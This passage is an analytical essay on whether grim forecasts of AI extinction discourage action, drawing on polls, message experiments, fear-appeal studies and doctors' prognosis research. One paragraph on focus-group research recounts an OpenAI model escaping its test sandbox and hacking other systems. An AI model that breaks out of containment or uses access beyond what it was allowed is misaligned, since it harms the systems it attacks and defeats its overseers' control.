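One reader turned the charge of "doomerism" against pessimism about slowing AI down. Amodei writes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and he can't see how anyone could persuade them to stop. He thinks a slight slowdown is possible by denying those countries advanced chips and using the lead to build AI more carefully. His pessimism about a larger slowdown could be self-fulfilling in the way he describes, since governments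 that consider an agreement impossible won't try to negotiate one, but it could also be correct. Greenblatt thinks that both sides could verify and enforce a slowdown. He is also pessimistic, because he doesn't expect enough political will for it, but he still wants the US government to pursue a deal.

### A mood of the times

The friend may also have absorbed some gloom about the future before the researcher said anything. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Émile P. Torres (2026) describes an "existential mood", a public mood that arises from the answers people take for granted to questions about human extinction. The questions are whether extinction is possible, how probable it is, whether it is getting more likely, whether it could happen soon, and whether it is inevitable in the long run. The title is a political scientist's answer when Torres asked him, around 2017, how he was doing.

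Torres argues that for nearly all of Western history, almost everyone believed humanity was indestructible. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought all humans would one day disappear but later come back. Christians expected the world to end but humanity to survive, because they believed people had immortal souls. This confidence weakened in the nineteenth century as Christianity declined. In the 1850s, physicists recognized that the second law of thermodynamics would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. In 1903, Bertrand Russell wrote that everything people had achieved must end up beneath "the debris of a universe in ruins". Torres thinks many people at the time felt this doom deeply.

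If so, the friend may supply the despair himself. He has grown up with books and films that treat extinction as something to grieve, and he hears grief even when the researcher gives him only a number. Torres is writing about whole societies, so applying the claim to a single conversation is also an inference.

People in a society can also share the answers without sharing the mood. Torres relies heavily on poems, novels and essays, whose authors may have felt more strongly about the prospect than their neighbors did. Shapira has interviewed people on the street who told him on camera that AI is going to kill everyone. He suspects that they don't lose sleep over it, because it seems unreal to them, like a drama. Russell, who was certain that everything would be lost in the end, spent much of his eighties campaigning against nuclear weapons.

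## Does hearing a grim forecast make people give up?

Amodei describes the belief that doom is inevitable as self-fulfilling, and a critic could say the same of grim forecasts in general. If the critic is right, the researcher makes failure slightly more likely whenever she tells someone "Probably we fail."

People who hear a grim forecast about AI may respond in several ways. They may feel afraid. They may become hopeless, which here covers both losing hope and deciding that nothing would help. They may come to support a policy, such as a law to slow AI development, or take action, such as writing to their representative. Any of these can happen without the others. Fear might prompt someone to write that letter, and someone else could tell a pollster they support the law without feeling or doing anything. To show that the forecast made someone give up, you would have to show that they did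 less than they would have done without hearing it.

### Experiments with messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, the effect critics of extinction talk had feared.

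These ratings measure beliefs, which come before any of the four outcomes. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk estimate. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded participants' feelings about AI, their support for AI policies, and whether they signed a petition, but the main text of their article doesn't report those results. The data are public, so someone could check whether people who had just read about extinction were less willing to sign.

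In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards these readers thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence that testing can make AI systems safe. The drop in confidence was about 37 times as probable if the packet had an effect as if it had none.

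The drop in faith in testing is the result that comes closest to hopelessness, because testing is one of the main things people can do about the danger. But someone who loses faith in testing may support a ban more strongly instead of giving up. Participants also answered different questions about testing before and after reading the packet, and the second set may have drawn lower answers regardless of what they read. Another 718 participants answered questions about testing before and after reading calmer material, so comparing the two groups would show how much of the drop came from the packet.

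The Harvard event came closer to measuring support for policy. Kestin and Soares also asked attendees whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%, so attendees became more convinced that the problem deserved attention even as they became more pessimistic. But the study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. The main analysis also left out 40 people who completed only the first survey, a group that would include anyone who went home early because they found the talk too bleak.

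### What people say would move them

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk ranked last of six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

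The survey recorded people's predictions about what would move them to act, rather than what they did. It also can't show that extinction messages put anyone off. The method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six make people more willing to act. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public, think people dismiss the extinction message partly because it reminds them of their own death. They may be right, but the survey didn't test this.

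In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

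For the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with a real event. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked other systems in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. They began to find catastrophe plausible, and the conservatives grudgingly accepted some regulation. So people can be horrified and still want something done. But Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and its script ended with a list of remedies, so the results don't show how people react to the horror alone. Some of the liberals doubted that companies would obey new rules or that the government could enforce them competently, and someone with enough of these doubts might well become hopeless.

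### The polls around September 2026

In September 2026, Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply brought talk of extinction to a very large audience. About a week later, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought that AI could destroy humanity. The word "terrified" comes from the headline, and people can think something could happen without being terrified. Plenty of people, for example, think a nuclear war could happen but don't feel terrified day to day.

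The most detailed poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on September 30 and found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Even more, 86%, favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

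People who had given up would have little reason to ask for AI to be slowed down. Still, agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and these answers show what people want rather than whether they think they can get it. The 73% figure doesn't measure only fear, either. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion of an earlier poll, pointed out that asking people how concerned they are about extinction is ambiguous. They may be reporting how worried they are, given how likely they think it is, or just agreeing that extinction would be bad.

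Polls that ask about feelings more directly show unease. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to choose any number of words to describe how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. In a recent Pew survey, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. People could give any of these answers with or without feeling hopeless.

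Years of warnings have also affected liberals and conservatives differently. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The best evidence that a grim belief can go with doing nothing comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters just before the summer. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction and didn't list it. That leaves about two of the 27 percentage points, so roughly 7% of those who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. (Rounding makes both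 figures rough.)

Hopelessness would explain this, since people who think they can't affect something may reasonably vote on other issues. But respondents may also have answered the extinction question without believing their answer very deeply. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right, though asking whether anything could prevent the extinction would have helped.

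People can also become more opposed to data centers without becoming more pessimistic about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares surveys from early spring and early summer, with 1,241 people taking both. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, which could easily be due to chance. However, people may oppose a data center because of its noise or their electricity bills.

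### Threat and efficacy

Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether frightening people works. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to get people to act on it, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarizes three defensive reactions to such messages that the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. People may stop paying attention, turn on the messenger, or later avoid the subject by forgetting it or playing it down. The friend at dinner might look at the menu, call the researcher a doomer, and forget her forecast within a week.

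In the 1990s Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built a model that predicts when this will happen. People who hear about a danger weigh two things:

- Threat depends on how bad the danger is and how likely it is to affect them.
- Efficacy is the belief that an available action would work and that they can carry it out.

People ignore a warning if the threat seems small. If it seems large and they believe they can do something about it, they act against the danger. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a study of messages about alcohol, calls this "danger control". If the threat seems large but they see nothing they can do, they try to get rid of the fear instead.

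A forecast of extinction seems especially likely to make people try to get rid of their fear, because the threat couldn't be much larger and most listeners have no idea what they could do about it. But people can get rid of fear without despairing. Someone who decides that the forecaster is exaggerating ends up with a lower risk estimate and feels better. He does nothing about AI, but not because the forecast convinced him that doom was inevitable.

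The evidence supports only part of Witte's model. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined more than a hundred papers on fear appeals. On average, the messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behavior in the direction the campaigners wanted. Messages that included a statement about efficacy worked better, as Witte would expect, but those without one still helped somewhat. The team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

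*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes researchers who think fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors fear appeals, but the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

Behavior is much harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference. The review also cites an earlier analysis in which attitudes and intentions had a correlation of 0.64. If a frightening message improved attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations, and affected intentions only through attitudes, we should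 expect intentions to improve by about

0.3 × 0.64 ≈ 0.19

standard deviations, and behavior by less again. The same shrinkage should apply to discouraging messages, so a forecast that makes people somewhat gloomier may hardly change what they do.

Fear alone is also a poor guide to behavior. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites psychologists who pointed out that we can't predict from someone's fear whether they will sell their stocks, check the weather or run.

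### A gloomy message about the climate

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of motivating people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a gloomy message intended to produce negative emotions. A control group read a passage of literature instead. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. They could also complete up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out certain numbers on a screen. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page a participant finished.

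The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten interventions. None of the eleven reduced support for policy. But people who had seen the gloomy message appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group.

Three other interventions that weren't built around gloom also seemed to reduce tree planting, so the gloomy message's result doesn't prove that gloom makes people talk more and do less. One had participants write a letter to a member of a future generation, one invited them to work together, and one made climate change feel closer to home. All four interventions took a long time to complete, so participants may have skipped the dull tree-planting task because they had run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, some of the negative effects remained, and five interventions, not including the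 gloomy message, seemed to increase planting. Without the adjustment, no intervention led to more planting than the passage of literature did.

So the gloomy message may have reduced effort a little, or a long questionnaire may have, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The results also show why a study that measures only one outcome can mislead, because the sharing results favored the gloomy message while the tree results counted against it.

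Two other climate studies suggest that strong feelings and good information often don't lead to action. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters to American parents that seemed to come from the future. A letter from a parent's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger, and the study found clear limits to what such personalization can achieve, even when it engages people emotionally. It also cautiously suggests that describing several contrasting futures in one message may make the good ones seem less feasible. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, a very popular approach, did not change their behavior.

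### When doctors tell parents the odds

Doctors have faced a similar problem for much longer than AI researchers have. Some hold back part of a bad prognosis because they don't want to take away a family's hope.

In 2007 Jennifer Mack and her colleagues published a survey of 194 parents in Boston whose children were in their first year of cancer treatment. The researchers asked how much the child's doctor had told the parents about the prognosis, and how often the doctor's way of communicating made them feel hopeful. Nearly half said it always did. Parents who remembered hearing more about the prognosis were also more hopeful. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, each additional piece of information multiplied the odds of answering "always" by 1.6, which would turn an even chance into about 62%.

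Among parents whose children had less than a 25% chance of a cure, the multiplier was almost six without that adjustment. This estimate is very uncertain, since its P value of 0.03 implies a plausible range of about 1.2 to 30. But the whole range is above one, so there was no sign that a doctor's openness made these parents lose hope.

Pallimed (2007), a blog about palliative care, welcomed the study but pointed out that it measured parents' perceptions. Recording the conversations and measuring hope afterwards would be better, though very hard. Hopeful parents may remember their doctors as having been more open, or doctors may say more to parents who seem able to cope. Parents also reported whether the communication made them hopeful, and a kind, competent doctor could make them hopeful without leading them to expect a cure.

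In related research on parents of children with cancer, many found prognostic information upsetting. Those parents were no less likely than the others to want the information or to say that hope for a cure kept them going. Parents could be distressed without being hopeless, as the researcher's defenders would predict. But 61% of parents were more optimistic than the doctors about the chance of a cure, and some of them may have kept their hope partly because they hadn't fully accepted the forecast.

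A later study surveyed 353 pairs of parents and cancer doctors within six weeks of their first conversation about the prognosis. According to NEJM, parents who had received high-quality information reported more trust, peace of mind and hope, whether the child's chances were good or poor, and were no more anxious or depressed. But a doctor who explains things well probably does other things well too, so the information alone may not explain the difference.

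Research on seriously ill adults is less consistent. *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication*, a 2023 review, includes reports of some patients and relatives keeping their hope and others losing it. One relative described a man who knew his prognosis and suddenly became depressed in his final week. *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness*, a 2026 review, finds mixed evidence about distress and only limited evidence that discussing uncertainty reduces hope when patients want the discussion. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* found 18 relevant papers among 3,770 records. One of them, a study of only 12 patients, found no difference in do-not-resuscitate orders between those who had heard their prognosis and those who hadn't.

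How the doctor behaves also matters. In interviews for *We Were Still Left in the Back Field, Not Knowing* (2025), one parent recalled a doctor saying straight away, without any sympathy, that there was no cure. Another said the conversation had felt rehearsed. Both described being hurt by the delivery as much as by the news.

### How alike the audiences are

A parent in a hospital is in some ways a poor stand-in for someone who hears a podcast about AI.

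| | Parent of a child with cancer | Reader of a climate message | Listener to an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the forecast | A doctor who is treating the child | Scientists who largely agree | Experts who disagree widely |
| What the listener can do | Choose treatments, care for the child | Use less energy, vote, campaign | Vote, campaign, perhaps change career |
| Effect of one person's effort | Often large | Tiny for most people | Tiny for most people |
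| Value of partial success | Extra months, less pain | Less warming means less damage | Delay helps, but extinction leaves nothing to save |

Parents of a seriously ill child can still do a good deal. Even if a cure is unlikely, someone will tell them what to do the next morning, and the child needs them either way. They can also change what they hope for. *Hope in Pediatric Palliative Care* (2026) describes this as recalibrating hope rather than losing it. Someone who hears that humanity will probably die out gets no such guidance, and it isn't obvious what lesser outcome they could hope for. The medical findings therefore show that people can hear terrible odds and keep hoping, but the average person who hears a grim AI forecast on a podcast would probably do less well than these parents.

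Climate audiences resemble AI audiences more than the audiences for smoking and vaccination campaigns do. Preventing either climate change or an AI catastrophe takes cooperation among millions of people, and each listener can leave the work to others, whereas someone who hears a warning about smoking or vaccination can remove most of the danger by acting alone. But most participants in the 63-country experiment already believed in climate change, with an average belief of about 86 on a scale of 100, and they had been hearing about practical remedies for years. AI audiences are still working out whether the danger is real, so a forecast may do more to change their minds and less to tell them how to help.

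All of these studies also measure only the effects of brief exposure. Nobody in them read about extinction every evening for a year, as some people on AI forums have done. The person who blamed "Death with Dignity" for months of poor mental health was exposed to far more than five headlines, and these experiments can't rule out harm from such heavy exposure.

### Does predicting doom help to bring it about?

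For a grim forecast to be self-fulfilling by making people give up, five things have to be true:

1. The forecast raises listeners' risk estimates.
2. They lose hope, or decide that effort is useless.
3. They do less as a result.
4. What they would have done would have reduced the risk.
5. The lost effort is worth more than any effort the forecast inspires.

There is reasonable evidence that hearing a grim forecast raises people's risk estimates, at least among newcomers. Of the 15 people at Harvard who had known only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate after the talk and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove much, but if the pattern is real, a talk is least likely to raise the estimates of the people whose work matters most.

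Almost nobody has tested whether a higher estimate makes people hopeless. The readers who lost confidence in safety testing are some evidence that it does, though the parents in Boston are some evidence against this. Forecasts that call doom *inevitable*, the kind Amodei was attacking, may well do more harm, but none of these experiments tested them separately. Even the packet that Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday" said that "immediate, proactive measures are needed".

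Researchers could give all participants the same 80% estimate, tell half of them that regulation could lower the risk and the other half that nothing could, and then invite everyone to write to their representatives. If 10% of the first group and 8% of the second wrote letters, the experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than both groups combined would need.

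Hopelessness probably does reduce effort among people working on AI risk, but most people who hear a grim forecast aren't working on it. They have no effort to reduce, so the forecast can only discourage them from something they might have done later. The claim that grim forecasts make people give up is therefore most plausible for people already in the field, such as the alignment researcher who reportedly became less motivated after hearing that every plan would fail. There is also anecdotal evidence of the opposite effect, since "Death with Dignity" prompted at least one reader to start working on alignment.

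Lost effort also matters only if it would have helped, which depends on whose effort it is. A senator who privately concludes that regulation is pointless could make a large difference, whereas a voter who decides not to write a letter makes almost none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experiments on individuals do not show how talk of catastrophe affects institutions' agendas and funding. Those effects could easily be larger than the effect on the average reader.

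The overall effect of a grim forecast also depends on how many people it prompts to start working on AI safety. Suppose a grim interview reaches 1,000 people who work on AI safety and a million who don't, and 5% of the workers quit. Recruiting 50 of the million, or one in 20,000, would match their number. If each experienced worker gets as much done as ten beginners, it would take 500 recruits, or one in 2,000. Whether a forecast helps or harms could therefore depend on a response so rare that a survey experiment would miss it. Even among the 10,800 participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one in 2,000 would be about five people.

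## How can a speaker state a grim estimate honestly without conveying despair?

Frightening messages tend to work better when they include something people can do about the danger. A conditional forecast lets a speaker include this without softening her estimate.

Suppose the researcher at dinner puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60% on the present course, and at 10% if the major powers reach an effective agreement to stop the race. She gives the agreement a 20% chance. Her overall estimate is

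0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

If she tells her friend only "50%", he won't know that she thinks an agreement would cut the risk by 50 points. A fatalist who puts the risk at 50% with or without an agreement would give him the same figure. If she shares all her numbers, he can also work out how much partial progress would help. Each point added to the chance of an agreement takes half a point off the risk, so a campaign that raised that chance from 20% to 30% would lower the overall risk from 50% to 45%.

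The speaker has to say how likely she thinks the agreement is. If she gave it one chance in a thousand, her overall estimate would be 59.95%. If she told her listener only that an agreement would make everyone much safer, she would be right, but he could easily take more hope from that than she has.

She should also check that the agreement itself would cause the drop. Governments might be most willing to sign one after AI progress had stalled, and the risk would then be low partly because of the stall. In that case, she would have to tell him how many of the 50 points she credits to the agreement.

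### A title that starts with "if"

The best-known conditional forecast about AI is the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI that outperforms every human at every mental task. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes the book's full claim, which adds two conditions to the title: that the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques", and that they understand AI about as poorly as people do now. Soares gave both conditions, and added "anytime soon", before he answered the question in a podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025).

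*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies that the chance of everyone dying is close to 100% if someone builds superintelligent AI, but it leaves open how likely someone is to build it. Two readers could fully accept the title and still disagree about humanity's prospects. One might put the overall risk at 90% because she expects AI companies to keep trying to build it, while the other might put it at 5% because he expects governments to stop them.

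"I'm not here saying we're going to die," Soares told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). He also told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he wasn't calling the outcome inevitable, although he thinks nobody could prevent it after a certain point. He would expect humanity to be past that point if an AI smarter than any person, and a thousand times faster, were running on computers that nobody knew about.

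The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is still easy to misread. Many people assume that someone will build superintelligence sooner or later, so they read "if" as "when". They then attribute the resulting despair to Soares and Yudkowsky, even though the title gives no probability that anyone will build it.

### What a clear statement contains

A speaker can state a grim estimate clearly by giving the event and its date, the probability and the conditions it assumes, what would change the estimate, and what she is doing about the risk. If she also wants to mention a feeling, she can label it as a feeling.

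The researcher might start with a bleak sentence such as "AI is probably going to kill us all." She could then replace it piece by piece, using extinction as the event, 2050 as the date, and the figures above.

| What she says | What her friend learns |
|---|---|
| "If development carries on like this, I think there's a 60% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050." | Which disaster she means, by when, and how likely "probably" is |
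| "With an international agreement that worked, I'd say 10%." | She isn't a fatalist |
| "I give that one chance in five, so it's about 50% overall." | She doesn't expect the agreement to happen |
| "I'd go lower if we could reliably tell when a model is deceiving us." | Her estimate depends on evidence that he can ask about |
| "I'm working on ways to check that countries keep to a deal." | She hasn't resigned herself to the outcome |
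| "Some days it makes me very sad." | How she feels, which he would otherwise have guessed from the number |

She could change the last line to "I'm pretty cheerful, actually" without touching any of the others.

In casual conversation, a speaker can say, "Probably we fail, unless governments step in, and I'm working on that." This includes the condition and her own effort, and a friend can ask about the rest. In a lecture or an article she has room for everything, but she should keep the condition in the same sentence as the number, because reporters and listeners often repeat only the striking part.

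Leaving out the speaker's continuing effort can do as much damage as leaving out the estimate's condition. *I wanna Gandalf here* describes getting the impression from an interview with Yudkowsky and from "Death with Dignity" that he had given up. It doesn't object to grief, but asks for someone like the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, who keeps going with a nearly insane plan because it is the only one he has.

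Soares covered most of the list in his conversation with Bateman. He thought superintelligence could arrive that year or in ten years, and probably wouldn't take twenty. He wanted an international treaty to stop the race, and suggested that doubters watch for AI systems doing long, difficult tasks on their own initiative. When Bateman asked how it felt to hold these views, Soares said he had mourned when he first recognized the problem, around Thanksgiving 2012, and doesn't let it disturb his sleep much. He also said he had no hope in alignment research these days, which a careless listener could take to mean he had no hope at all.

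People who suspect that a forecaster is gloomy by nature may want to know what she expects from other dangers. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on their book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power and genetic engineering, and probably somewhat less worried about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. These comparisons are more useful than calling themselves realists, since nearly everyone thinks they are a realist. A record of their past forecasts on those subjects would be more useful still.

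### How doctors break bad news

Many doctors learn a six-step method called SPIKES, which Baile, Buckman and colleagues (2000) published for conversations with cancer patients. They had polled people at a cancer conference about the hardest part of giving bad news, and more than half chose being honest without taking away hope. The steps are:

1. **Setting:** find somewhere private and sit down.
2. **Perception:** ask what the patient already understands.
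3. **Invitation:** ask how much the patient wants to know.
4. **Knowledge:** warn that bad news is coming, then give it in plain words and small pieces.
5. **Emotions:** notice how the patient reacts and respond to that before going on.
6. **Strategy and summary:** agree on a plan, if the patient is ready to discuss one.

The second and third steps would help the researcher most. Her friend may have asked how it will all turn out because he wanted her forecast, or just to make conversation. She can find out by asking, "Do you want my real estimate?" She can also ask what he has already heard. Baile and colleagues point out that the effect of bad news depends on what the person was expecting, so a friend who had read that doom was certain might be relieved to hear 50%.

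They also describe a doctor being too blunt, telling a patient that they have very bad cancer and will die unless they get treatment immediately. They expect this to leave the patient isolated, and later angry with the doctor. The doctor's forecast is conditional, so including a condition isn't enough to make a warning bearable. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is just as blunt, and its readers are in a worse position than the patient, who can at least accept treatment. A reader can't stop superintelligence alone and needs to hear what one person could usefully do.

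Baile and colleagues also warn against saying "There is nothing more we can do for you", because a patient who can't be cured may still want pain relief. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, likewise tell doctors to emphasize that there are always care options.

McCollom and Tsang describe the method's spread to emergency medicine, pharmacy and dementia care, but its popularity doesn't show that it helps patients. Baile and colleagues admitted that they hadn't derived it entirely from data, and in their workshops they measured whether doctors became more confident. Some patients interviewed for *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists* worried that a doctor who followed a strict protocol would seem more distant.

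The medical steps for breaking bad news assume a conversation. *Breaking Bad News to Learners*, which adapts them for teachers, notes that students have fewer choices than patients, who can let someone else make their decisions. People reading a headline have hardly any choice, because they see the news before anyone can ask whether they want it. A lecturer can at least say that she is about to give a number, pause afterward, and leave plenty of time for questions.

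### Hoping and preparing

*Hope for the Best, and Prepare for the Worst* (Back, Arnold and Quill, 2003) suggests that doctors and patients do both at once. Its main example is Mr. J., a father of two whose lung cancer has not responded to two kinds of chemotherapy. When his doctor brings up preparing for the worst, he says he feels she is giving up on him. She answers that she talks this way with all her seriously ill patients, and that preparing helps her arrange good care whatever happens. Later it turns out that he is worried about how his wife will cope.

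Mr. J. resisted the conversation for a reason that had little to do with his odds. The friend at dinner might say "Don't be so gloomy" because he is thinking about his children, and arguing with him about percentages would not address that concern. *Softening Our Approach to Discussing Prognosis* (Lakin and Jacobsen, 2019) addresses the same fear of abandonment by stressing that the problem is the advancing disease, not a clinician who has lost hope. The researcher could similarly talk about what the companies are doing instead of saying that she can't see a way out.

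Back and his co-authors also consider a woman with breast cancer who prepares only for the worst and is so afraid of dying in pain that she has been stockpiling medication. Her doctor can promise her good pain control and encourage her to hope to see the birth of her first grandchild in three months. Someone who already expects an AI catastrophe may likewise be helped more by a modest, near-term hope, such as the passage of a particular bill, than by an argument that the risk is really 40%.

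Preparing for the worst makes less sense when the worst is extinction. Mr. J. can write a will, but a will is useless if nobody survives to inherit. The closest equivalent is to prepare, while people can still act, for the possibility that one's hopes are wrong. Soares told Mounk that he advises lawmakers to preserve the option of shutting AI down later. Someone who hopes alignment turns out to be easy could still support that.

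Back and his co-authors acknowledge that some patients won't want to hope and prepare at the same time, and that families may hear a mixed message. They also had little data on whether the approach improves patients' lives.

### "Apocaloptimist"

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's 2026 documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, follows Roher, an expectant father, as he asks dozens of experts what is going to happen. Silverstein (2026), in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, describes the film as setting dread against almost utopian optimism without trying to settle which is right. One interviewee calls AI the last mistake humans will get to make, and another calls this the best time in history to have a child.

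In Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, Roher explains "apocaloptimist" as a refusal to choose between apocalypse and rose-colored optimism. He thinks AI can do serious harm and that people can still shape what happens. To those who say everyone is doomed, he replies, "Collective action matters." This definition fits a conditional forecast well because it combines danger with a belief that effort makes a difference. It doesn't specify a mood, so a miserable person could be an apocaloptimist.

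The film seems to mix estimates and moods. According to Screen Daily (2026), it turns to hopeful voices after Roher's wife worries that he has become too depressed. The reviewer found those voices facile and Roher's relief unconvincing. Taking a break from the subject or talking to someone about his fears would have been reasonable if he wanted to feel better, but people chosen for their cheerfulness are a poor source of evidence about the risk.

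A viewer who hears 90% from one expert and 2% from another might settle on 46%, which neither expert believes, and on a mood between theirs. Averaging forecasts can be sensible for someone who can't judge the arguments, provided that the experts are a fair sample and are forecasting the same thing. The film's optimists often forecast something else. Guillaume Verdon, who founded an AI startup, promises a world without poverty, disease or global warming. He is describing how good the future could be if AI goes well, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could agree with him.

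Soares and Yudkowsky also reject weighing happy stories against gloomy ones. They imagine a forecast that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Anyone with enough imagination could write hundreds of stories about how that happened without making the forecast any more likely to come true.

When fatherhood comes up in the film, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that he isn't scared and that he is expecting a child in March. He has described a feeling and a plan, so viewers can only guess whether he thinks the risk of catastrophe is low. The directors could have asked each expert separate questions about how likely catastrophe is, what conditions that estimate depends on, how they feel and what they plan to do.

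### Speakers who have lost hope

The researcher's colleague really does despair. If he gives his 95% estimate in a calm voice, he isn't deceiving anyone, because people don't normally expect a forecaster to report his mood. But if his friend asked how he was coping, "I'm fine" would be a lie, while he could honestly say "I'd rather not talk about it tonight."

Some listeners have a stronger claim to know about the speaker's emotional state. If he gives a number without his reasoning and expects people to rely on it, they might reasonably want to know that he has been depressed for a year, since that could have affected his estimate. A student who asks him whether to join the field should also hear how the work has affected him, because she is deciding whether to risk the same.

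A speaker could also show too much emotion. Yudkowsky objects to public displays of despair and Bloom shares his grief openly, while the doctors' advice falls in between. Baile and colleagues let a doctor acknowledge her own sadness with a sentence such as "I was also hoping for a better result", but they keep the conversation about the patient. *I wish things were different* (2001) adds that a doctor who expresses sorrow after a medical error may also be asking the patient to forgive her. Similarly, a researcher who breaks down in front of an audience may be asking it for comfort, and one who helped build the systems he fears may be asking for forgiveness. He can reasonably ask his friends for either, but it is a lot to ask of strangers who came to learn about AI.

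Unlike a doctor giving a patient a cancer prognosis, the researcher is included in her own forecast of human extinction, and so is her family. An audience may find it strange if she never mentions that. The colleague could say, "I put it at 95%, and I've lost hope. But I work with someone who gives the same number and hasn't." He would then be honest about his despair without presenting it as a consequence of the number.

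A fatalist has a harder problem. If he puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% with or without an agreement, he has no good news to give in a conditional forecast, and he shouldn't invent any. But he can say "I don't know of a plan that would work" instead of "No plan would work", which also covers plans that nobody has thought of and would need far better evidence. He can add that other well-informed people disagree.

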